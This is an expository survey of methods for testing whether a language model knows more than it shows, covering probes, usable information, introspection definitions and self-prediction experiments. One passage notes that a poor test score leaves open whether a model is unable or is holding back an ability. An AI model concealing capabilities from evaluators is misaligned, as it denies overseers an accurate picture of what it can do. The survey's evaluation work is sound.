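# Outside Predictors as Baselines for Claims That a Language Model Knows More Than It Shows

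## What it means to say that a model knows more than it shows

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It writes an answer by picking continuations one small piece at a time. Researchers sometimes claim that a model, here called the *target model*, knows more than its answers show. The claim may concern the world (the model has stored a fact that it fails to state) or the model itself (it has information about its own reliability, settings or future behaviour). To test either claim, an evaluator needs to know how well an *outside predictor*, which is a person, program or second language model that cannot look inside the target model, could have predicted the same thing.

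Suppose an evaluator asks a target model 1,000 trivia questions, and it answers 500 correctly. For each question, the evaluator saves the numbers the model has computed after reading the question and before writing any of the answer. The evaluator then trains a small classifier on some of these records to predict, from the saved numbers alone, whether the model's answer will be right. On questions left out of its training, the classifier is correct 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are invented, but experiments like this are common. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call this task hallucination prediction, using "hallucination" to mean any incorrect answer.

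The classifier's success does not necessarily mean that the model has private knowledge of its own reliability. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it from the evidence.

The 75% does not yet support that conclusion. Suppose half the questions were about science, where the target got 375 of 500 right, and half were about history, where it got 125 of 500 right. Anyone who knows this record can predict "right" for every science question and "wrong" for every history question, and will be correct 750 times out of 1,000 without looking inside the target. The saved numbers almost certainly encode the subject of the question, since the target needs it to answer, so the classifier may have learned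 the same rule.

A question's subject is only one such shortcut. Seo and colleagues point out that a model that guesses has an even chance on a yes-or-no question but practically none on an open one. A classifier can also learn which sort of question tends to have a faulty answer key. For example, a key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers as wrong. Difficulty is another shortcut, because a reader who has never seen the target model answer a question still knows that asking for the capital of France is easy and asking for the second wife of a minor composer is hard.

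Seo and colleagues therefore divide the information in the saved numbers into question-side information, such as subject and type of question, which any model could have, and model-side information, such as whether this model has the needed fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, make nearly the same distinction between a public and a private component. A the target model's weakness in history is a fact about that model, but it is not evidence of privileged access, because anyone with enough of the model's past answers can discover it. If the classifier and a well-informed reader get the same score, that would not prove that private knowledge is absent, because they may reach the score in different ways.

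Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) had undergraduates try to recall the answers to general-information questions and then rate their feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory even though it cannot be recalled. They compared each student's own feeling of knowing with two predictors that had no access to that student's mind, namely other people's feelings of knowing for the same question and the question's general difficulty. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) also asked how far such predictions rest on behaviour that an observer could see. Their 106 target subjects tried the questions, predicted which of the unanswered ones they would recognise, and then took a multiple-choice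 test. The trivia experiment with a language model needs the same kind of comparison.

### Internal states, probes and scores

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The model keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding two contributions to the list. An attention component brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms what is already there. These lists are the model's *internal states*, also called hidden states or activations. In Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, each list has 4,096 entries.

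After the last layer, the model turns its list into a probability for every token that could come next, called its *output probabilities*. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, so an answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.4. A model can give the correct answer a substantial probability and still write a different one, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model shows should also look at the probabilities when the provider makes them available.

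A *probe* is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to predict a label from internal states. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number in the list by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a score. Training finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples and does not change the target. High accuracy means that the label can be recovered from the internal states. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not mean the target uses the information, because a representation may hold material left over from earlier processing that no later layer draws on.

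*Fine-tuning* a model means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the weights that govern its computation. Evaluators fine-tune a target model to answer questions about itself. They can also fine-tune a second model on records of the target's behaviour to make it a well-informed outside predictor.

A probe with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred training questions can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. Evaluators therefore score predictors on *held-out test data*, meaning examples not used in training. Ashuach and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the questions into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, hold out whole datasets. They might train a model to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia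 passages and test it on the second character of its continuations of lists of animals. In the trivia case, a random split like the one in cross-validation guards against memorised questions, but the rule "science right, history wrong" would still predict well on the test questions, because they come from the same mixture as the training questions.

Accuracy is also misleading when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. If the target answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a predictor that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate without using any information about the questions. Many studies therefore report the *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (here, a question that the target gets right) than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as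 half. The predictor that always predicts "right" gives every question the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1. The science-and-history rule has an AUC of 0.75, which is quite good for a predictor that uses only the topic.

### What the evaluator is trying to predict

Claims about what a model knows conflate several prediction targets, and an outside predictor that is a fair baseline for one target is useless or unbeatable for another.

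An evaluator may want to predict *what the model will output*, whether or not that output is correct. Binder and colleagues show a model a prompt and ask about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether the number it would produce is even or odd. They then check the prediction by running the model on the prompt. If the model would wrongly continue a sequence with 7, "odd" is the correct prediction. An outsider who knows only the right continuation is therefore poorly equipped for this task. A suitable outsider has seen a great deal of the target's past behaviour, and the best candidate may be another language model fine-tuned on the same records as the target. A simple minimum baseline is to predict the most common response every time, which is correct 80% of the time if the target produces even numbers in 80% of cases.

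A model often needs no inside source to make a true statement about itself, as examples from Binder and colleagues show. A model can correctly report that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, but so can any other model that multiplies. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" may be true, but the training data or the prompt probably supplied it. A model might also say "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication." If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, an outsider who saw them could reach the same conclusion, but if it included none, the statement could come from within the model.

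Predicting *whether an answer is true*, as in the trivia case, depends on facts about the world as well as the model. Which outsider is suitable depends on when the prediction is made. Before the target answers, the outsider has to judge how hard the question is for this target, and needs a sample of the target's earlier successes and failures. After the target answers, knowledge of the subject may be enough. For example, someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" as wrong while knowing nothing about the model that wrote it. Seo and colleagues chose to predict before the answer because afterwards the task is partly reading comprehension.

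*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses candidate answers to test whether a model stores facts that it does not express. It ranks correct answers against incorrect ones, once by the model's output probabilities and once by a probe on its internal states, and compares the two rankings. The measure for each question is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order, which is closely related to the AUC. The baseline is the knowledge the model itself displays, so an outside predictor's guess about the question's difficulty would not be a relevant comparison.

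Every experiment on correctness should check whether its labels depend on the target model. Seo and colleagues object to SelfAware, a dataset that other researchers built to measure whether models know the limits of their knowledge, because it fails this check. It labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model, so a predictor can get all of those labels right without revealing anything about a particular model.

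The remaining possibility is *a fact about the model's internal state or configuration*. The best-studied example is the sampling temperature, a setting that affects which token a model picks next. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, while at a high one it often picks a less likely one. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a correct judgment here need not involve introspection. They compare it to taking a sleeper's temperature and showing the sleeper the thermometer on waking. The sleeper can then say correctly whether there is a fever, but so can everyone else in the room. The right outside predictor for this task is another model given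 the same prompt and the same sentence. Records of the target's past answers to trivia questions would help it little.

### What the predictor is allowed to see

Predictors also differ in how much of the target they can see at the moment of prediction.

A predictor with access to *the input text only* is given the question or prompt, but no information about what the target did with it. It may still learn from the target's past results during training, because the restriction applies only to what it is given about the new case. Such a baseline can be as simple as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) studies a probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests before the model starts writing it. Longer prompts may go with harder tasks, so the probe might have picked up only length. The study therefore evaluates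 prompt length alone as a predictor, and separately removes from the model's internal states whatever length explains linearly.

A predictor with access to *the input and the model's outputs* can also read the answer, sample more answers to the same question and check how much they agree, ask follow-up questions, and use output probabilities where they are available. A user or an outside auditor has roughly this access. Such predictors range from someone with a single transcript to someone who can make a million queries, so a comparison means little until the evaluator has stated the limits on data, queries and computing.

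Anyone who can record a model's activations can normally also read the prompt and run the model. A probe's score may therefore come entirely from information available without access to the internal states, as in the trivia case. The relevant measure is how much the probe outperforms a predictor with less access, and the right predictor depends on the claim. To show that a model holds a fact it does not display, the probe has to outperform a predictor that uses only the model's outputs. For a claim of privileged self-knowledge, the comparison must include what other people and other models could have worked out.

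Two kinds of predictor are easy to misclassify. A probe on the internal states of a second model that reads the same trivia question is still an outside predictor, since it never uses the target's internal states. Ashuach and colleagues build their comparison on probes of that kind. The second case is a self-report, such as a model's statement of how confident it is. Anyone can read that statement, but the model could draw on its internal states to produce it. The target is then acting as an *inside predictor* of itself, and the comparison with outside predictors is needed to establish whether it used that advantage.

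### Why evaluators care

Much of the interest comes from the hope of learning about models by asking them. Binder and colleagues imagine models that report their beliefs, their goals, or even whether they are suffering, and note that people currently presume such answers to be artifacts of training data. A model's account of itself adds nothing to the public evidence if an outsider could infer all of it from that evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests this by checking whether a model's statements about itself describe other models just as well.

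Errors matter more when the claim is that a model is concealing an ability. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so a poor performance leaves open whether the model is unable or is holding back. Gekhman and colleagues add that undisclosed knowledge is a risk if it surfaces unexpectedly and reveals sensitive information. An evaluator who reports hidden ability because of a probe's results may delay a release or set off a costly investigation, even though the probe may only have been sorting prompts by topic.

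Reading a model's internal states requires access that many outside evaluators do not have, and analyzing them in detail takes computing and a good deal of researchers' time. Barez and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over whether tools that translate activations into plain language give an investigator anything that a careful reading of the transcripts would not. Such a tool is worth using for a given task when it beats the best predictor the evaluator could have built without it for the same money and effort.

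## Definitions: what the outside predictor may see and spend

A language model computes its internal states from its weights and the text it has read and written so far. An outsider with the same text and a copy of the weights can repeat the calculation and get the same states. If a probe on those states predicts the model's mistakes, the outsider can run the same probe, so the model has no advantage. Any gap between inside and outside prediction must therefore come from something the outsider lacks, such as the weights, the computing power to use them, or examples to learn from, so the comparison needs to state the limits on the outsider.

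### Why an unlimited outsider leaves no gap

We can make this argument exact with information theory. The *entropy* of an uncertain label Y, written H(Y), measures in bits how hard the label is to predict. It is the average of −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the label that turns out to be true. A label with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is "right" 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after the predictor has seen X.

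Let X be the text, W the weights and S the internal states. For someone who already has the text and the weights, the states add this much information about the label:

I(Y; S | X, W) = H(Y | X, W) − H(Y | X, W, S) = 0

X and W together determine S, so seeing S removes no further uncertainty and the difference is zero. The outsider may still predict badly, for instance if the target picks its words partly at random, but then a probe on the states will do no better.

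If the outsider doesn't have the weights, the target's states can carry information that the text lacks, because they depend on the particular model that produced them. But the outsider can often get that information by questioning the target. In the trivia example, a record of past answers was enough to show the target's weakness in history.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to BERT, an early transformer from Google. Researchers had trained many probes to find out what BERT's internal states encode about grammar, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. But BERT's states hold no more information about the grammar than the sentence itself does, because processing a sentence cannot add information to it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing may not be well grounded until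 researchers define what it means for information to be easy to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues also show how a poor outside predictor can create a false gap. Nobody can measure the true conditional entropy of a label directly, so evaluators train a predictor and use its average error. This overstates the entropy by however much the predictor falls short of the ideal one. Suppose an ideal reader of the trivia questions would have 0.50 bits of uncertainty left, while the evaluator's hastily trained reader has 0.70. The extra 0.20 bits will look like knowledge hidden in the target. Shortcomings in the probe on the internal states make the gap look smaller. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, and the same advice applies to the outside predictor.

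### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In standard information theory, an encrypted message says as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computing could break the cipher. For any real reader it is nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* V, which is the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. A rule f takes an input x and gives each possible label a probability, written f[x](y). The uncertainty that remains is that of the best rule in the family:

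Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Here "inf" means the lowest value that rules in V can reach or approach. Hᵥ(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who sees no input, and the *usable information* in X about Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

The family V must let the observer ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, these quantities equal the standard ones. For any smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does for the reader of the cipher. A language model's layers can similarly make a property of a sentence easy to read off when it was previously hard to compute.

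A claim of hidden knowledge concerns what the internal states add to something the outsider already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to cover this. For a baseline B, such as the text of the question, the usable information that the states add is:

Iᵥ(S → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, S)

This gap depends on *predictor capacity*, meaning what the predictor can compute and learn. In an invented example, a target model answers 1,000 questions, half about science and half about history. In each subject, half the questions ask for a name and half for a date. The target is right on 90% of the science names and history dates, but on 10% of the science dates and history names. One number in its internal states is 1 for the two kinds of question it usually gets right and 0 for the other two.

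| Rules the predictor may use | Uncertainty given the text (bits) | Uncertainty given the text and the internal number (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no test on a single feature | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One yes-or-no test that may join two features with "and" | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| A separate prediction for every combination of features | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Testing only the subject doesn't help, because the target gets half the questions right in each subject. The test "science and name" helps somewhat, since it separates 250 questions on which the target is 90% accurate from 750 on which it is 37% accurate. A predictor that treats all four combinations separately does as well from the text as it could from the internal states. The target is the same in every row, so saying that it "holds 0.53 bits of hidden information" would describe the limits of the weakest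 predictor.

The gap may widen as predictors improve, because a larger family of predictors lowers both uncertainties in the formula and may lower the one that includes the internal states by more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that states can encode a label in a highly nonlinear form, which leaves a simple probe with little usable information. In that case, a more capable predictor may extract more from the states before it becomes able to predict the label without them. The average can also hide variation between cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also defines the measure for single examples, where it can be negative because a predictor sometimes does better by ignoring its input.

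Conditioning on the baseline also solves a problem in the trivia example, where a probe and a well-informed reader might reach the same score in different ways. Subtracting one score from the other would give zero, even if the probe used information the reader lacked. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one predictor on the baseline alone and another on both the baseline and the internal states. If the second predictor does better, the states contribute information that the baseline lacks.

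One experiment compared simple subtraction with the conditional method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The label was each word's part of speech, and the baseline was ELMo's initial representation of the word, which doesn't depend on context. With subtraction, the first of ELMo's two contextual layers scored 0.04 bits higher than the second (0.20 against 0.16). With the conditional method, the difference was only 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20). Much of the information that the second layer appeared to lose was already in the baseline.

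Usable information can overstate what an outsider could predict in practice, because it assumes that the observer finds the best rule in the family, however hard the search. A family of large neural networks may contain an excellent rule that no evaluator could find with 200 training examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound is tighter with more examples and looser with richer families. An evaluator therefore has to state the data and training budget as well as the kind of predictor. An outside predictor is *feasible* if it stays within limits on computing, data and queries that the evaluator sets in advance.

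### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers usually call a model's knowledge of itself introspection, but they disagree about whether the definition should mention an outsider.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define introspection without reference to an outside predictor. On their "lightweight" definition, a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Many philosophers hold that people have privileged access to their own minds. Others think people infer their own states much as they infer other people's, by applying a general understanding of minds to their own behaviour. The lightweight definition follows the second view, so it doesn't require privileged access.

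The requirement of a causal link still excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model described brainstorming, imagery and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They judged that it was most probably imitating how human writers describe their work, and that the description had no relevant causal link to what had happened inside the model. A model's report of its sampling temperature can pass the same test, because the temperature affects the style of the text and the model reads the text and bases its judgement on that style.

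An evaluator can check for such a link by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. This check is worth doing before any comparison with outside predictors, because a report that stays the same whatever the state is carries no information about that state. The definition does not cover whether someone else could have made the same report.

Binder and colleagues build the outsider into their definition. A model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if it meets two conditions:

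1. M1 correctly reports F when asked.
2. A stronger language model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

M2 may be fine-tuned on the data or given it in the prompt. The definition excludes facts that follow from the training data, by logic or by generalisation, but does not specify how M1 gets the remaining facts.

Song and colleagues instead define introspection as a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than "any process with equal or lower computational cost available to a third party". Introspection need not be perfectly reliable. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation, which presumably excludes an experimenter who chose the setting that the model has to report. They argue that introspection matters in practice because it would let people do without external evaluators, and a report offers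 no such benefit if an external evaluator could match it with no more computation.

### Who counts as the outsider, and how to count the cost

In the definition by Binder and colleagues, the outside predictor, M2, is a language model. A purpose-built statistical program or a person with a spreadsheet does not count, even if either would predict the target better. The definition also does not specify whether it is enough for one M2 to fail or whether every stronger model must fail. If one is enough, an evaluator can make a model appear to introspect by choosing an M2 that is strong in general but badly suited to the task.

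The test that Song and colleagues propose covers every process available to a third party. This closes the loophole but makes a positive claim impossible to prove by experiment, because somebody may later think of a better method that uses the same amount of computation. An evaluator can only show that a claim holds up against a serious list of rival methods. The third party may also look inside the model. If a model could report something that a third party could discover only with a probe that requires a lot of computation, Song and colleagues would count the report as introspection.

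Binder and colleagues' definition sets no limit on the resources an outside predictor may use, and it needs one. An outsider with all of a model's training data, the details of its training and unlimited computing could train something close to a copy. In their experiments, M2 receives examples of M1's behaviour instead of the full training data, and they assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this purpose. That assumption is reasonable when the task is to predict the same sort of behaviour, but less safe for a fact that M1's training data would reveal and the examples would not.

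Song and colleagues set a limit on computation. A third party who runs the same calculation on less efficient hardware pays more money but uses the same amount of computation. They do not specify whether the computation used to prepare a predictor counts, and this can decide the result. Suppose a probe needs 500 labelled questions, each of which requires one run of the target. This preparation adds 0.005 runs per prediction if an auditor makes 100,000 predictions, but 50 runs per prediction if the auditor makes only ten, which is far more computation than asking the model would take.

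They also suggest that some internal states should not count. A model might be able to read the value of a single neuron with little computation, and few people would call that introspection.

### Running a copy of the target

The definitions differ most clearly when the outsider can run the target. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict the second character of its own answer by *self-simulation*, internally computing the answer and then extracting the character. A different model cannot do that because it computes different answers.

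Anyone who can send prompts to the target can run it on the original prompt and look at the second character of its response. This is almost perfectly reliable when the target picks its most likely token every time. It also takes no more compute than asking for a prediction, since that request contains the original prompt plus a question about it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would be the practical way to find out.

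Read literally, Song and colleagues' definition excludes self-simulation of short answers whenever the third party may run the target model. Yet they cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also accept self-simulation as privileged access, arguing that an external observer cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. (They separately require that the model represent its own states as such.) Both judgements make sense if the outsider has the prompt but cannot run the model, but an auditor with ordinary access to the model can run it.

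A copy is less useful when running it takes a lot of computation. Suppose a model could accurately forecast, in one short reply, the outcome of a task that takes it a whole day. An outsider could learn the outcome by having a copy do the task, but that would take far more computation than the forecast. Such a forecast could meet the standard that Song and colleagues set, provided that no predictor using less computation matched it. It would also be more clearly useful than a prediction about the second character of a word.

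### Asking the target many times

Repeated sampling raises a similar difficulty, because an outsider may be able to infer from many answers what no single answer reveals. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented agents. An agent called Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, and one called Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the agent chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

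The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per agent. They used logistic regression, a standard method for measuring how much each factor contributes to a two-way choice, to estimate the weights the model was now using. The estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models could not see their earlier choices. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. For the same models without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general ideas about what people want in a condo explain very little of the accuracy. When the researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for half the agents, the correlations for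 the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

These results are impressive, but whether they show privileged access depends on the outsider. The models without fine-tuning are weak outsiders because they never saw the 5,000 training choices. Those choices follow from the assigned weights, so a competent statistician could use them to estimate the weights. A statistician who recovered the assigned weights exactly would match the weights the models actually use at 0.84 and 0.87, well above the models' own reports. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, an M2 that could do this analysis on the training data would defeat the claim of privileged access.

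Singh and colleagues also point out that the weights can be estimated from the target model's later choices, which is how the researchers measured them. The model's access to the weights is therefore privileged compared with that of an observer who sees only a single conversation, but not compared with that of an observer who may sample the model's choices. An outsider allowed 50 choices per agent could run the same regression that produced the weights used as correct answers.

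Giving the outside predictor fewer choices might change the result. A single choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a single report gives an estimate of all five weights. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per agent. If a report and a choice take about the same compute, the fair comparison under Song and colleagues' definition is between ten reports and a regression on ten choices, which is little data for estimating five weights. The reports could be more accurate than that regression even if they are less accurate than one on 50 choices.

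Randomly assigned weights are valuable here because nobody can guess them. Plunkett and colleagues found that their training also improved reports about preferences they had not instilled. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. These preferences are more like those an auditor would want to know about, but they are easier for an outsider to guess because they may resemble common human tastes. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices may have disposed the models to describe the weights correctly without inspecting how they decide.

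### Two studies of temperature reports

Song and colleagues tested their definition on the temperature task, where a target could in principle have an advantage over another model. Suppose that at the default temperature of 1, the target gives one word a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. It would pick the less likely word about 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 28% of the time at 1.5. Someone who knew these probabilities could treat each unlikely choice as evidence of a high temperature. The target computes them whenever it writes, but another model has to estimate them from its own probabilities.

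Their first study examined whether models track the temperature or only the style of the sentence. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence. In the same reply, the model then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The researchers ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, which makes 567 replies per model.

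The wording of the prompt largely determined the answer. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The subject mattered less, although three of the four reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. Comșa and Shanahan gave examples of Gemini 1.0 Pro judging its temperature correctly at both a low and a high setting, but noted that it was not always accurate and that they were making a conceptual point. The new results suggest that the causal link they described is real but weak, and that an instruction about style easily outweighs it.

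The second study added the outside predictor. Song and colleagues gave all four models each sentence written at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, along with a description of what the prompt had asked for, and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. They then compared the original judgement of the model that wrote the sentence with that model's judgement in a fresh conversation and with the other three models' judgements. The original self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' guesses.

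This is limited evidence against privileged access in these models on this task, because neither the self-reports nor the guesses were more accurate than chance. Two-thirds of the prompts told the model what style to write in, which hides much of the effect of temperature from any reader. The comparison shows that the models did not use an advantage, but not whether they had one. A program that read each model's output probabilities for its own sentences could help settle that by showing how much evidence of the temperature was available.

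## Experiments in which models predict themselves and each other

In the temperature study, neither the models' judgements of themselves nor their guesses about each other beat chance, so comparing them revealed little. Binder and colleagues reduced the risk of this result by first training both predictors for the task. In *self-prediction* a model predicts its own behaviour, and in *cross-prediction* it predicts another model's. Their experiments test whether self-prediction is more accurate than cross-prediction when both predictors have learned from the same sort of records.

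### How the head-to-head test works

The researchers ran the test in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (Llama 70B for short). With Llama 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the outside predictor, it goes as follows:

1. The researchers give Llama 70B a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and save its response. They set the temperature to 0, so the model picks its most likely token every time.
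2. They turn the saved response into a question about a hypothetical prompt: if you were asked to continue this list, what would be the second character of your response? If the model continued the list with "Somalia", the correct answer is "o".
3. They fine-tune Llama 70B on about 30,000 such questions and answers, drawn from six datasets.
4. Fine-tuning slightly changes how Llama 70B responds, so they train GPT-4o to predict the fine-tuned version. GPT-4o gets the same number and mix of examples.
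5. Both models then predict the fine-tuned Llama 70B's responses to prompts from six other datasets.
6. The researchers repeat the procedure with the roles swapped, so that GPT-4o is the target and Llama 70B the outsider.

The questions ask for a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical wording and just respond to the prompt. The models also have to answer without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise the target could write down its response and read off the second character.

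Swapping the roles separates a special advantage in predicting oneself from general ability. If Llama 70B predicts itself better than GPT-4o does, it may just be better at this kind of question. Suppose a predictor's accuracy is the sum of its general skill *s*, the ease *e* of predicting that target, and a bonus *b* that applies only when a model predicts itself. The target's lead over the outsider is then:

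Llama 70B as target: (s_Llama + e_Llama + b) − (s_GPT + e_Llama) = b + (s_Llama − s_GPT)

GPT-4o as target: (s_GPT + e_GPT + b) − (s_Llama + e_GPT) = b + (s_GPT − s_Llama)

The difference in skill raises the target's lead in one direction and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the two leads average to b. Real accuracies may not add up so exactly, but a lead in both directions is hard to explain by a difference in skill.

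Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama 70B scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model therefore predicted itself better than the other model did, by 16.7 and 12.8 points respectively, an average of just under 15. More training examples did not close the gap. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, led by only 0.8 points when it predicted itself.

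A score of 49.4% is hard to judge because some questions have two possible answers and others have dozens. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with the baseline of always guessing the most common response. Before fine-tuning, only GPT-4o beat this baseline, barely, with 32.6% accuracy. Its rise to 49.4% after fine-tuning may overstate what it learned about itself, because models without the fine-tuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as errors. The fine-tuned GPT-4o beat the baseline on some properties of its responses but not on others, such as the third word.

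### Calibration and changed behaviour

Two further experiments address the possibility that the target had only learned its training examples better than the outsider had.

The training examples showed the target's most likely response to each prompt, but not how likely the alternatives were. A predictor that gets those probabilities right must have learned about them in some other way. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated predictor of the second character of its response would answer "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

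Binder and colleagues measured calibration by sampling responses and predictions 20 times each on 1,000 prompts held out of training. For the second character of Llama 70B's animal names, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points before fine-tuning. Self-prediction training cut it to 8.7 points, while cross-prediction training left it at 21.3. This is good evidence that the target used something besides the training examples. However, Llama 70B's advantage in calibration was clear on first words and second characters, but not on multiple-choice answers or ethical choices.

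In the other experiment, the researchers changed the target's behaviour after its self-prediction training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its responses to other prompts. The new examples included no self-prediction. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions therefore depended at least partly on how it currently worked, not only on a description of itself that it had learned earlier.

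However, this experiment had no outside predictor. Binder and colleagues argue that a second model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. That is plausible, but a second model might still have learned to predict some of the change from the 1,000 responses. Measuring how much would require a direct comparison.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the target's advantage could come from self-simulation. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" in one layer and extract the "u" in later layers. GPT-4o cannot predict Llama 70B this way, so it has to use examples to learn where the two models differ.

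Self-simulation would explain the calibration results, because a model that computes probabilities for its possible responses could use them in its prediction. It would also explain why the models failed to beat the common-response baseline when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review they would write would be favourable. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so it cannot work out a long response before giving a one-word prediction. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check for self-simulation, so it remains a hypothesis.

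Self-simulation requires very little self-knowledge. A model would answer the question "What is the second letter of the next animal after sheep, lion, cow?" by choosing an animal and taking the second letter of its name, even though the question doesn't mention the model. Adding "if you were asked" need not change that process. The target then predicts itself well because it is computing its own response, and it need not represent any fact about itself. This is still an advantage over an outsider that cannot run the target, but it gives little reason to trust the model's account of its goals, which the model cannot check by completing a short prompt.

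The wording of the questions may also have made prediction harder for the outsider. GPT-4o learned to predict Llama 70B from questions addressed to "you", so it had to give Llama's response instead of its own. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and their early experiments supported that.

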